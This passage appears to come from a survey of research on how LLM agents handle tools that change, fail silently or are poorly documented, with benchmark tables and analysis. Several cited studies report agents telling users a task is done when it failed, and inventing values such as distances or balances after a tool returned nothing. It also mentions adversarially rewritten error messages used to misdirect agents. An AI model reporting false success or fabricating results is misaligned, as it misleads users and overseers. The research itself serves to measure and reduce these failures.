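With the coordinates tool, the RL copy's accuracy fell by 18 points compared with the renaming test, the same loss as the SFT copy's. But only about three of the RL copy's calls in the whole test went to the trap, so it evidently did not choose the tool by its memorised name, and its loss needs another explanation.

The RL copy averaged 2.45 calls per question with the trap and 2.66 without it. Over 880 questions, that is about 185 fewer calls, close to the 160 correct answers it lost. The agent may have avoided the old tool without turning to the new one, and answered without looking up the coordinates. This is a guess, since none of the published transcripts of this test shows it happening. This explanation would not cover the distance trap, where the RL copy made slightly more calls than before and did call the old tool.

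The untrained model also lost 5 to 9 points, so some of the harm may come from a longer tool list that contains two related tools, one with a strange description.

Lv and colleagues report that robustness falls as training goes on. In this test that is true of RL, whose retained accuracy fell between steps 40 and 280 for all three tools, for example from 93% to 80% with the coordinates trap. Between steps 200 and 800, SFT's retained accuracy fell only with the distance trap, from 78% to 63%. It rose from 49% to 69% with the coordinates trap and from 32% to 50% with the adult-price trap.

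### A changed discount

In the second test, Lv and colleagues changed the fraction of a ticket's full price that a tool returns. In training, `get_adult_cost_by_name` returned half and `get_child_cost_by_name` returned a fifth. For the test, they changed the fraction to 0.1 for one tool at a time and put the new value in that tool's description.

The factor matters when a user asks for the original price. If the full price is *P* and the factor is *f*, the tool returns *d = fP*, so the agent has to compute *P = d/f*. Suppose the adult tool returns 18.8. With the new factor, the full price is 18.8/0.1 = 188. An agent that still uses the old factor gets 18.8/0.5 = 37.6. In general, if the factor changes from *f* to *f′* and the agent keeps dividing by *f*, its answer is

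(f′/f) × P

which is a fifth of the true price for adult tickets and half of it for child tickets. Either could pass for a ticket price.

The SFT copy scored 82.3% with the original factors, 68.9% with the changed adult factor and 76.5% with the changed child factor. The RL copy scored 92.3% and 92.6% with the changed adult and child factors, about a point higher than with the original ones. The average number of calls hardly changed for either copy, so the SFT copy probably made the right calls and then got the arithmetic wrong. If about 34% of the test questions concern prices, the SFT copy's 13-point loss with the changed adult factor equals about two-fifths of those questions.

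The habit took time to form. After 200 steps of SFT, accuracy was no lower with the new factors than with the old ones. By step 400, the model retained only 85% of its accuracy when given the new adult factor, and further training made little difference.

In one transcript, the SFT copy noticed the change but still got the answer wrong. The tool returned 18.8, and the agent correctly stated that the factor was 0.1, but then wrote that 18.8/0.1 was 94. That is 18.8 divided by 0.2, the old factor for child tickets. The example is labelled as the adult tool, and the paper attributes the error to the agent using that tool's old factor of 0.5, which would have given 37.6. Either way, the agent had read the description correctly, so a test that only asked it to state the current discount would have missed the failure.

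The RL copy scored 92% when the adult-price tool had a new factor, but 64% when the same tool was used in the trap. With the new factor, the familiar call was still right, and the agent only had to put a different number into the last step. The trap required it to give up the familiar call and find another tool. Success at one kind of documented change is therefore poor evidence of success at another.

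### When the description does not mention the change

Now suppose the adult tool's factor changes to 0.1 but its description still gives 0.5. An agent will turn 18.8 into 37.6 whether it follows the description or relies on memory. The result doesn't reveal the change, because the old tool would have returned 18.8 for a ticket costing 37.6. To detect the change, the agent needs other information, such as a price it already knows, an earlier result for the same place or a second tool that reports full prices.

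In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared changes that agents could look up with changes they could not. They built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In some cases a field was renamed, and in others a number kept its range but changed its meaning, so that priority 1 went from highest to lowest, or a duration was in seconds instead of minutes. The services accepted calls written for the other version and returned the usual acknowledgement. Such differences exist in real software. Python numbers the days of the week from Monday and JavaScript from Sunday, and two programs that connect agents to the task manager Todoist use opposite priority scales.

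The researchers tested six models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. Each agent did a task either with no earlier task or after a similar one on the same or the other version of the service. The agent could always search the service's documentation, which either was complete or gave a value's range ("an integer from 1 to 4") but not its meaning. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

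| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task, same version | Earlier task, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Meaning missing | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The agents could have avoided these failures, because the documentation was complete. Agents that had not done an earlier task usually looked up what they needed, but those that had done one looked it up in at most 6% of runs. Even when the tool definition in the prompt listed the new field, the success rate was only 49%. One GLM agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but kept using that field, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

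When the meaning was missing, inexperienced agents relied on their own assumptions. They succeeded in every case where January was month 1 and in 40% of cases where it was month 0. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a benchmark of realistic complications in tools, includes descriptions that omit a unit, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, and counts inferring a sensible default as correct. That is reasonable for the benchmark's own tools, but the month example shows that it works only if the service uses the same default as the agent.

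Experienced agents did worse than guessing because they always tried the old meaning first. In these runs, the user's first request stated the rule explicitly, for example that priority 4 was the highest, and nothing later in the conversation contradicted it. The problem was that the agents rarely checked the result, not that they misread the request. In 92% of the failed runs they told the user that the task was done, and with complete documentation they did so in 347 of 348 failed runs.

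In another test, Xu and colleagues told agents in the final request to consult the documentation first, and every agent did. Success rose to 99% where the documentation was complete, but only from 23% to 25% where the meaning was missing. Telling agents to read back the stored record and correct any mismatch raised success in the second case to 69%. This worked because the services displayed stored values in plain words, such as "Highest" or "Tuesday". However, it took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents whose experience was still valid.

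In this experiment, the model picked up the habit from the old call in its prompt, whereas SFT on the sandbox's tools stores the old behaviour in the model's weights. A model with no training on a tool can therefore acquire an outdated habit after using it once, and more use made the habit stronger. In a related test with complete documentation, success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

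### Live services that accept a call and misread it

An experimenter's servers may accept outdated calls more readily than real services would, but many commercial services also accept calls they do not understand. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, describe a service for finding people by job and company. A search for the seniority level `vp` at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people. The same search with `vice_president` returned none and reported no error. When the size range was written `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service silently dropped that condition and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size range.

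To find such failures, the researchers compared three calls: one without the parameter, one with a valid value and one with an altered value. If the altered call returns the same records as the call without the parameter, the service has ignored the altered value. They made 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated a rule in a form software can check, such as a list of permitted values, the caller got a proper error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in the description, the call failed silently in 44 of 61 cases.

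They then gave ordinary requests to twelve models from eight families. When a description listed every permitted value, the models used the values correctly about 90% of the time. When it gave only examples, they chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts. The agents detected the resulting failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and in another 12% they made up a figure. Putting the permitted values in the schema reduced the errors to none out of 89, so the missing information was the cause.

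These services had not changed, so the experiment measures the effect of incomplete documentation rather than drift. But if a company replaced `vp` with another label without updating the description, an agent would be in the same position. All four researchers list an affiliation with Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the vendors. That service also checks every call against the schema, which may partly explain why the errors for machine-readable rules were so consistent.

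A tool's report of its results can also mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search that returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. The agent reviewed the 20 and had no reason to look for more. A second model checking the answer against the tool's output would have approved it, because the output did not indicate that another 4,752 documents matched.

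### What agents can learn by trying a tool

If the documentation is missing or wrong, an agent can still experiment. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested how much GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini could learn this way. After an agent attempted a task, a second model read the record of its calls and rewrote the tool descriptions. The agent then tried again with the new descriptions.

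This worked well for simple functions from BFCL. When the researchers hid the tools' names and parameters but left the descriptions, both models at first scored zero because they kept calling the tools with no arguments. After a few rounds of trial and rewriting, GPT-5's accuracy reached 86%, compared to 95% with full documentation. With meaningless names and no documentation, it still reached 80%.

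Rewriting the descriptions worked less well when the calls were easy to make but the tools differed in quality. In a chess environment, the agent chose among four engines, each specialised in one stage of the game. GPT-5 picked the best engine 64.4% of the time with accurate descriptions and 23.5% without them, about the same as choosing at random. Rewriting the descriptions raised this to only 40.1%, even though the model that rewrote them had feedback on which choices were good. On a set of difficult searches, rewriting raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with accurate descriptions. An agent can discover a missing argument from a single failed call, but it needs many uses to learn the strengths of a chess engine or a search tool.

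In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh and colleagues gave tools random identifiers and no descriptions. They also tested what happens when a familiar identifier starts to run a different function. Between tasks, 7 of the 28 identifiers exchanged functions without notice. Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 20 episodes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 18 each. Weaker models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 12 completed episodes to 7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 9 to none.

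Even the successful models found the new functions inefficiently. The seven functions always moved in a cycle, each taking the identifier of the next. Suppose the agent calls the identifier that used to read files and gets a network test instead. If it remembers where the network test used to be, it should call that identifier next, and so on until it finds the file reader. This takes at most six extra calls. A task needs four functions, so the chance that at least one has moved is

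1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4) ≈ 0.71

and the expected cost is about 0.71 × 6, or 4.25 extra calls per task. In completed episodes, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used roughly 18 to 19 extra actions for each task after the first. Part of the excess was unavoidable, because neither had tried all 28 functions before the first change and so could not always follow the cycle. But Toh and colleagues found that the models mostly searched through the identifiers one by one.

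This kind of change is easier to detect than a new discount, which can cut a price to a fifth of what it should be without any label to show it. Each function's output kept its distinctive labels, so an agent could recognise which function had produced it.

An agent can also respond to an unexplained change by spreading its calls over several tools. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at any time. The working group changed during the session, while the tool descriptions stayed the same. After a change to a group that had never worked before, gpt-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, deepseek-v4-pro 66%, mimo-v2.5 60% and gemini-3.5-flash-lite 39%. But gpt-5.5 did so largely by calling several groups on each turn, and only a quarter of its calls went to the working group. This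 approach depends on broken tools reporting failure, which a tool with an undocumented change may never do.

*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) proposes collecting real outputs once for each set of tools and showing them to the agent later, instead of experimenting again in every task, because methods that rewrite descriptions or gather feedback during tasks used 1.7 to 2.3 times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling. A saved output can correct a description that was wrong from the start. If the tool changes later, however, the saved output becomes an outdated example in the prompt unless someone repeats the calls and compares the results.

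## Learning of a change from errors and return values

When a tool's description is out of date, the reply to a failed call may be an agent's first sign of the change. Such a reply can contain everything the agent needs or almost nothing. Lv and colleagues compared four kinds in the Beijing sandbox, making one tool fail at a time:

- **Named replacement:** "The tool is unavailable now! Please use the 'lookup_location_latlong' tool instead."
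- **New parameter value:** "The mode is updated now! Requires mode=3." The mode is a verification code that some tools require with every call.
- **Bare error:** "This tool is unavailable now."
- **Empty result:** a null value or an empty set, with no warning.

Every test except the one with a new parameter value included a spare tool that could do the failed tool's job. As a control, Lv and colleagues added the spare tool while the original still worked. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for the SFT and RL versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

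| Reply | SFT, distance | SFT, coordinates | SFT, adult price | RL, distance | RL, coordinates | RL, adult price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure, spare tool added | 81.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 88.5 |
| Named replacement | 58.1 | 65.1 | 48.9 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.5 |
| New parameter value | 58.2 | 58.6 | 56.0 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Bare error | 58.8 | 61.5 | 45.7 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 54.3 |
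| Empty result | 57.7 | 62.2 | 45.8 | 69.2 | 68.3 | 50.0 |

When a replacement was named, the RL copy kept 97 to 99% of its original accuracy and the SFT copy kept 59 to 79%. The RL copy scored within one question of its control result, so its small loss came from the longer tool list, not the failure.

The more informative message barely helped the SFT copy, whose accuracy with a named replacement was within four points of its accuracy with a bare error or an empty result. SFT had evidently removed an ability the model already had, because the untrained model scored about 23% with a named replacement and 23 to 26% in the control. With a new parameter value, the untrained model scored about as well as when nothing had changed.

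In one transcript, the SFT copy correctly gathered from the message that the mode was now 3. It then inferred that this made one of the two places "the main point" and looked up a phone number instead of repeating the call with the new value.

### How often agents made the corrected call

To measure how quickly an agent adapts, Lv and colleagues define an exploration score,

AES = exp(−(n − 1))

where *n* is the number of repeated invalid attempts. An agent that switches after one failed call scores 1, while one that needs two or three failures scores 0.37 or 0.14.

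This formula alone can't have produced the published scores. The SFT copy averaged 0.0000 when the distance tool needed a new mode, which under the formula would take about 11 invalid attempts per question. But it made only 2.9 calls per question in total, as many as when nothing had changed. Any run in which the agent never made the corrected call must have scored zero, so the score mostly reflects how often the agent made that call.

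| Reply | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named replacement | 0.72–1.00 | 0.12–0.32 | 0.99–1.00 |
| New parameter value | 0.65–1.00 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Bare error | 0.33–0.80 | 0.01–0.21 | 0.15–0.52 |

The RL copy's training environment returned only basic error codes, with no advice on what to do next. The copy's skill at following advice therefore probably came from the original model, and RL preserved it but SFT did not. RL did not preserve every skill, since the RL copy scored 0.15 after a bare error from the adult-price tool, compared with 0.58 for the untrained model.

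In the named-replacement test, nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/320 for the distance tool, 1/270 for the coordinates tool and 1/370 for the adult-price tool, which suggests that the failures affected 320, 270 and 370 questions respectively. If so, the test set has more price and distance questions than the shares for the whole dataset imply, and the obsolete tools in the trap test may not have spoiled unrelated questions after all.

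On this reading, empty results were even more damaging than they appear in the table. When the adult-price tool returned nothing, the RL copy answered 339 fewer questions correctly than in the control, a loss equal to about nine-tenths of the affected questions. Its overall accuracy of 50% came almost entirely from questions that didn't need the tool.

The SFT copy did not react to empty results. It called the spare distance tool once in about 2,500 calls when the original returned nothing, and once when the original worked. The RL copy used the spare price tool for 7.5% of its calls, up from 4.5%. Outside the sandbox, an empty result may be correct, so switching tools is not always right.

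### When following the correction is not enough

The RL copy generally used explicit corrections well, but the distance tool's new mode was an exception. The model made the corrected call on every affected question, yet its accuracy fell from 91.4% without the new mode to 68.5% with it. The gap was smaller at step 160, when the model scored about 82% without the new mode and 78.5% with it, so later training improved its performance only on the unchanged tool.

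It is not clear what went wrong after the corrected call. The RL copy made about 475 more calls than usual over the whole test. If the change affected 320 questions, one retry per question would account for only 320 of the extra calls, so the agent often made further calls. Whatever the cause, a high exploration score shows only that an agent accepted a correction, not that it completed the task.

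Accepting a correction also helps only if the correction is true, as every correction in the sandbox was. An agent that obeys every message about a replacement tool would be easy to misdirect. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), a benchmark with repeatable tool faults, includes adversarially rewritten error messages.

Lv and colleagues also tested failures with no alternative tool, where the right response is to say that the task can't be done. After 800 steps of SFT, the model said this in 0.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. In one transcript, the distance tool was unavailable and the SFT copy reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if it had calculated it. The RL copy sometimes declined, but in another transcript it acknowledged the failure and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres.

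### ToolEVO, an earlier way to teach adaptation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already tried to train models to use such replies, with a method called ToolEVO. Their paper, *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. In ToolEVO, the model's prompt describes an old set of tools while the server runs a new one, so the model can learn about the new tools only from the server's responses.

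ToolEVO distinguishes two kinds of error. An invocation error means that the call has a wrong name or parameter, which the model should correct. A deprecation error means that the server no longer offers the tool, and the message recommends a newer one, much as the sandbox names a replacement.

To collect examples of recovery, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of calls. The search repeats four steps:

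1. It starts from the user's request and follows the most promising branch to its end.
2. The model proposes several next calls from there.
3. The model continues from one of them until the task ends, earning a reward of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
4. The search updates the average reward of every call along that branch.

In the first step, the search picks the action *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

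Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the action's average reward so far, P is the probability the model assigns to the action, and N counts visits. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a state nine times. A call with P = 0.5 has failed twice and succeeded once, so its value is −0.33 + 0.38, or about 0.04. An untried call with P = 0.2 and a starting Q of 0 has a value of 0.6, so the search tries it next, even though its P is lower.

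Earlier methods often stopped or backtracked when a call failed. ToolEVO keeps the error in the trajectory, has the model reflect on the cause, and continues from there. After a successful call to a new tool, the model can also use an action called `UpdateTool` to write a description of that tool into its own prompt. Chen and colleagues collected about 30,000 trajectories this way and trained models on successful ones with supervised fine-tuning.

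The models were tested on ToolQA-D, a set of questions about seven collections of data, such as flights and Airbnb listings. GPT-4 made two new versions of the tools by randomly changing their names, parameters and response formats. ToolEVO was trained on only one of these versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the easier questions.

| Model | Old tools | First changed version | Second changed version |
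|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT on old tools | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no added training | 65.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 |

The trajectories for ordinary SFT came from the same kind of search, but on the old tools. The comparison therefore suggests that the model benefited from training on changed tools, not just from more or better examples. It also shows that SFT can teach recovery if the recorded trajectories include it.

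Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only five points on the second changed version without this training, so a strong 2024 model could already use such error messages on easy questions. On the harder questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 45.3% to 32.1%, while ToolEVO's fell from 30.3% to 28.3%.

Reflecting on errors helped ToolEVO more than rewriting the prompt. On the easier questions with the second changed version, removing `UpdateTool` lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 55.4%, while removing reflection on invocation errors lowered it to 41.7%. In separate tests with Llama 3 models, changed parameters did more harm than changed names, and changed response formats did little harm. The sandbox agents lost at most a point when results arrived as loose text instead of JSON. Reading an unfamiliar reply is apparently much easier for these models than recovering from a failed call.

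### Diagnosing the failure

Newer models still have trouble with this. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks in which tools are unreliable but the right answer can still be reached. One of its five categories, specification drift, covers tools that no longer match their documentation, for example because a field has a new name or a value has a new unit. GPT-5.4 scored highest in this category, at 51.8%, followed by Qwen-3.0-30B at 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.4%, and MiniMax-M2.7 scored lowest, at 29.1%.

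These scores don't show how much the drift lowered accuracy, because they have no baseline from the same tasks with accurate documentation. Tian and colleagues made that comparison for five models on 200 tasks from all five categories, and found that the faults lowered accuracy by roughly 35 to 50 points.

After a first failed call, every model most often called the same tool again, in 44 to 76% of cases. Retrying can work after a timeout, but when a field has a new name it can work only if the agent also changes the call. In nearly half of the failed runs, the agent kept making calls without recovering.

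The researchers then had the five models retry the tasks they had failed, either with a short explanation of the problem with their tools or with ten more rounds of interaction and no explanation. The explanation raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, and the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, reached 84% with the explanation and 52% with the extra rounds.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is diagnosing a fault rather than recovering from it. The sandbox results for RL support this, since the same model switched tools reliably when an error named the replacement but often did not after a bare error. However, an explanation of a fault may also suggest the remedy. Both conditions depended on the experimenters knowing that the first attempt had failed, and an agent in ordinary use often does not know this.

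### Failures that look like successes

The status label on a tool's reply can matter more than the reply's content. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash request a value, such as an account balance, from a tool that never returned a usable one. They counted the model's answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply did not support or gave a false reason for not answering.

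When the reply had the status "error", none of the model's answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok", the model answered dishonestly much less often if the result was empty (8.1%) than if the value was corrupted (23.3%) or replaced with "[REDACTED]" (45.3%).

This is compatible with the sandbox's poor results with empty replies, because the two tests measured different abilities. Sethi and colleagues tested whether the model honestly reported a failure when no other source existed, while the sandbox tested whether the agent found another tool.

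When the prompt required the model to declare whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. This fits the view that the model could recognise most of these failures but did not always check for them.

### Results that contradict what the model remembers

An agent that receives a valid result also has to use it, even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returned a value, such as a company's share price, that differed from one the model might remember.

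The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86.3% of tasks. Most models failed mainly by not calling the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, skipped the call in 15.6% of tasks and ignored the result in 4.4%. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, ignoring the result in 30.4%. Models ignored results more often in finance than in cybersecurity, perhaps because they had stronger priors about prices, but Soni cautions that the domains may differ in other ways.

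*ToolFailBench* rewards a model for accepting a surprising value from a tool, which is right when the tool is accurate. After an undocumented change, accepting such a value can lead to an error, so a high score is not evidence that a model would notice the change.

### Tools that stop working during a session

In Ye's set-shifting test, described earlier, only one group of tools worked at a time. Calls to the other groups reported only that they had failed, so the agent had to find the working group by trial and error. The table shows the share of turns completed after the second change, along with a control in which the working group stayed the same.

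| Model | No change | Back to the first group | To a group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did better when the change took them back to tools that had worked earlier in the session. An update that replaces a tool with a new one is more like the case in the last column, since the agent has no previously working tool to return to.

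Ye then added an instruction to reuse the most recently successful tool and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each agent by multiplying the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The instruction raised gpt-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Mimo-v2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and gemini-3.5-flash-lite's from 0.25 to 0.32.

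For gpt-5.5, much of this gain was in efficiency, because it had already completed most turns by calling several groups at once. When the working group changed, deepseek-v4-pro had often failed to call the new one, but it stopped doing this when given the instruction. The other two models still failed to call the new group on about half of such turns, although they had the same instruction and failure signals.

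## Merged, split and reordered tools

Merging, splitting or reordering tools changes the dependency graph, and with it the plans that work. For the Beijing sandbox, it is easiest to draw this graph with each identifier as a point and each tool as an arrow, from the information the tool needs to the information it returns. Three of the 12 tools then form a loop:

name → coordinates → phone number → name

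The arrows in the loop are the tools `search_map_coordinates`, `find_contact_at_coords` and `caller_id_lookup`, in that order, and a plan is a path along them. Lv and colleagues added a tool that merges two neighbouring arrows in one test, and reversed all three arrows in another. The table shows the shortest route to two facts about a place named "jzqkxdvp".

| Wanted | Original tools | With the merged tool `get_tel_by_name` | Reversed loop |
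|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number (00000878) | name → coordinates → phone number | name → phone number | name → phone number |
| Coordinates (116.253952, 40.066328) | name → coordinates | name → coordinates | name → phone number → coordinates |

After either change, an agent can get the phone number in one call. The old two-call route still works after the merge but not after the reversal.

### Merged tools that leave the old route open

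Lv and colleagues tested three merged tools, one at a time. The table gives the final accuracy of each version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the reported call rate of the merged tool in brackets.

| Merged tool | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Name to phone number | 23.4% (6.1%) | 81.9% (0.5%) | 90.3% (4.3%) |
| Coordinates to name | 26.9% (27.7%) | 80.5% (1.0%) | 92.5% (6.5%) |
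| Phone number to coordinates | 35.7% (11.7%) | 80.7% (1.1%) | 87.7% (14.5%) |

The SFT copy almost never called the merged tools, yet its accuracy fell by less than two points. Accuracy is the wrong measure here because an agent can answer every question correctly without adapting to the change. A better measure would be how often the agent took the shorter route on questions that had one, but the paper does not report this.

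Because the RL copy made the fewest calls after the merge, Lv and colleagues conclude that it drops its memorised sequence and adopts the shortcut. But it already made the fewest calls before the merge, averaging 2.68 per question against 2.88 for the SFT copy. Its averages with the three merged tools were 2.69, 2.55 and 2.49, so only the second and third reduced its calls.

The paper does not define the denominator of its call rates, but they are probably shares of all calls. If 14.5% were a share of questions, the RL copy would have used the tool about 128 times, too few to explain a drop of about 167 calls. As a share of calls, 14.5% is about 320 uses, compared with 27 for the SFT copy and 400 for the untrained model. RL therefore preserved more of the model's tendency to use a new tool than SFT did, but it did not create that tendency. For the tool that converts coordinates to a name,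 the untrained model's call rate was four times the RL copy's.

The tool that converts a phone number directly to coordinates also raised the untrained model's accuracy by six points, presumably because a shorter plan gives a weak model fewer chances to make a mistake. The RL-trained copy lost nearly four points with the same tool, and at step 160 the loss was ten points.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore a merged tool. *CIPO* (2026), which trains agents to choose between single-step and composite tools, found that the better choice depends on the state of the task. Agents trained by SFT, or by GRPO with reusable skills added, did not match their choice of tool to the state.

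### A reversed loop

Reversing the loop makes some plans longer and others shorter. If the identifiers are numbered 0 for name, 1 for coordinates and 2 for phone number, getting from *i* to *j* takes (*j* − *i*) mod 3 calls in the original loop and (*i* − *j*) mod 3 in the reversed one. For two different identifiers, these counts add up to 3, so every one-call conversion becomes a two-call conversion, and vice versa.

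| Version | Original loop | Reversed loop | Retained accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3% | 20.2% | 69% | 3.71 → 4.24 |
| SFT, step 200 | 65.6% | 16.9% | 26% | 2.16 → 2.06 |
| SFT, step 400 | 80.8% | 13.4% | 17% | 2.81 → 2.85 |
| SFT, step 600 | 81.6% | 15.1% | 19% | 2.86 → 2.89 |
| SFT, step 800 | 82.3% | 39.7% | 48% | 2.88 → 2.43 |
| RL, step 40 | 54.0% | 37.4% | 69% | 2.28 → 2.17 |
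| RL, step 160 | 81.8% | 44.7% | 55% | 2.68 → 2.06 |
| RL, step 280 | 91.4% | 43.6% | 48% | 2.68 → 1.81 |

The RL copy lost more here than in any of the sandbox's other tests of changed tools. After step 40, RL added 37 points with the original loop but only six with the reversed one.

A developer choosing one of these models for the reversed tools would do best to go by absolute accuracy and pick the RL copy, which answers more than twice as many questions as the untrained model. Retained accuracy measures how much of a model's skill depended on the old arrangement. By that measure the untrained model looks the most robust, since it kept 69% of its score and both trained copies kept 48%.

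Even for that purpose, retained accuracy overstates how well the untrained model copes, because a model that can rarely complete a chain of calls has little accuracy to lose when the chain changes. Some questions, such as one asking for the district of a named place, need none of the reversed tools. If the SFT copy at step 400 still answered those as well as before, its 13.4% implies that they make up at most about a sixth of the test. Most of the untrained model's 20% could come from them.

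A third comparison avoids this problem by measuring how much of the gain from training survived. RL added 62 points with the original loop and 23 with the reversed one, and SFT added 53 and 19, so a little over a third of the gain carried over in both cases. At steps 200 to 600, however, the SFT copy did worse on the reversed loop than the model it started from.

The SFT copy's late recovery is unexplained. Between steps 600 and 800, its accuracy rose by 25 points on the reversed loop but by less than one point on the original loop. If training had stopped at step 600, SFT would have looked far worse than RL by every measure, so the tie at 48% may be a coincidence of one training run.

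### Did the agents memorise an order?

Lv and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training teach a fixed order of actions, which the agent follows even when the documentation gives a new one. They write that transcripts show both models assuming the old dependencies, but the appendix includes no transcripts from this test. It also doesn't give the rate of invalid calls, which would show whether the agents kept trying the old tools.

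The number of calls is some indirect evidence of whether an agent is still following its old plan. If it is, it should make about as many calls as before and get wrong answers, as the SFT copy did at steps 400 and 600. The RL copy made a third fewer calls than before, so it does not appear to have been replaying an old sequence from memory.

That drop probably occurred because the RL copy often stopped before it had the information it needed, as it sometimes did when a tool failed with no alternative. Shorter routes are unlikely to explain it, because two-call conversions would have to outnumber one-call conversions by 0.87 per question, and about a third of the questions need only one call in total.

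The new names could also have contributed, since the reversed tools are renamed too. For example, `search_tel_by_name` replaces `caller_id_lookup`. This is a weak explanation for the RL copy, which performed well when only `search_map_coordinates` was renamed, but three unfamiliar names at once might explain a good part of the SFT copy's loss.

Planning may have been harder, as the untrained model's nine-point loss suggests. Scoring the questions by route would help distinguish between the explanations. If agents fail even where the new route is shorter, extra steps cannot be the cause, and a memorised order becomes more likely. If they fail mainly where the route is longer, the problem is planning. The paper's retraining results for reversal cannot show which explanation is right, because the figures they give for ordinary SFT match those from the medical-domain test, not this one.

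### Splitting tools and bundling them

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested splitting, which Lv and colleagues did not. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, they built a simulated environment with 168 operations for devices and services such as thermostats, car windows and calendars, and rewrote its tools in 31 ways. A program translated every call back into the original operation, so the 2,748 requests and the correct actions stayed the same.

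Liu, Tan and colleagues merged and split tools differently from the sandbox. The sandbox merged two successive steps into one, while they bundled alternative operations under one name, which leaves the number of calls unchanged. Their thermostat tool, `set_thermostat`, takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. Splitting it by mode gives `set_thermostat_mode_heat`, `set_thermostat_mode_cool` and so on. Bundling it with the other climate tools gives a single tool, `execute`, whose `operation` field the agent sets to "set_thermostat".

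Splitting tools did little harm to most of the nine open models given all the tests, even when it produced more than ten times as many tools. Merging all the tools in a domain into one lowered success by a median of 19 points, but the effect varied widely. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77% to 7% and Gemma-4-12B from 79% to zero, while Qwen3.5-27B lost one point.

Many of the failures were calls in the wrong form. Qwen3-30B-A3B often chose the right operation but used its name as the tool name, as if `set_thermostat` were still a separate tool. When the experimenters executed such calls instead of rejecting them, the model's success rate rose by 69 points.

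The layout of the bundled tool mattered as much as the bundling. Qwen3.5-27B could still use the tool when each field name included its operation's name, as in `set_thermostat::zone`. Its score fell 64 points when the fields of all the operations shared one `arguments` object, perhaps because that schema does not show which fields belong to which operation. With all 168 operations in 12 bundles, seven of eight models scored 6 to 46 points higher when related operations were bundled together than when operations were bundled at random.

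The same pattern appeared when the researchers rewrote the tools of existing benchmarks. On BFCL, bundling tools cut Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 73% to 6%, while splitting them by listed values lowered it by one point. This test was harsher than the simulated one because software dropped invalid calls without an error message, so the model could not correct them.

*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate merging can help. It tested nine small models on the same functions, packaged as 8 to 10 tools, four, two or one. Average task completion was 42% with 8 to 10 tools, 49% with four, 42% with two and 36% with one, and eight of the nine models did best with four. With a single tool, the models answered without calling anything in 28% of runs, and some called memorised tool names that the server did not offer.

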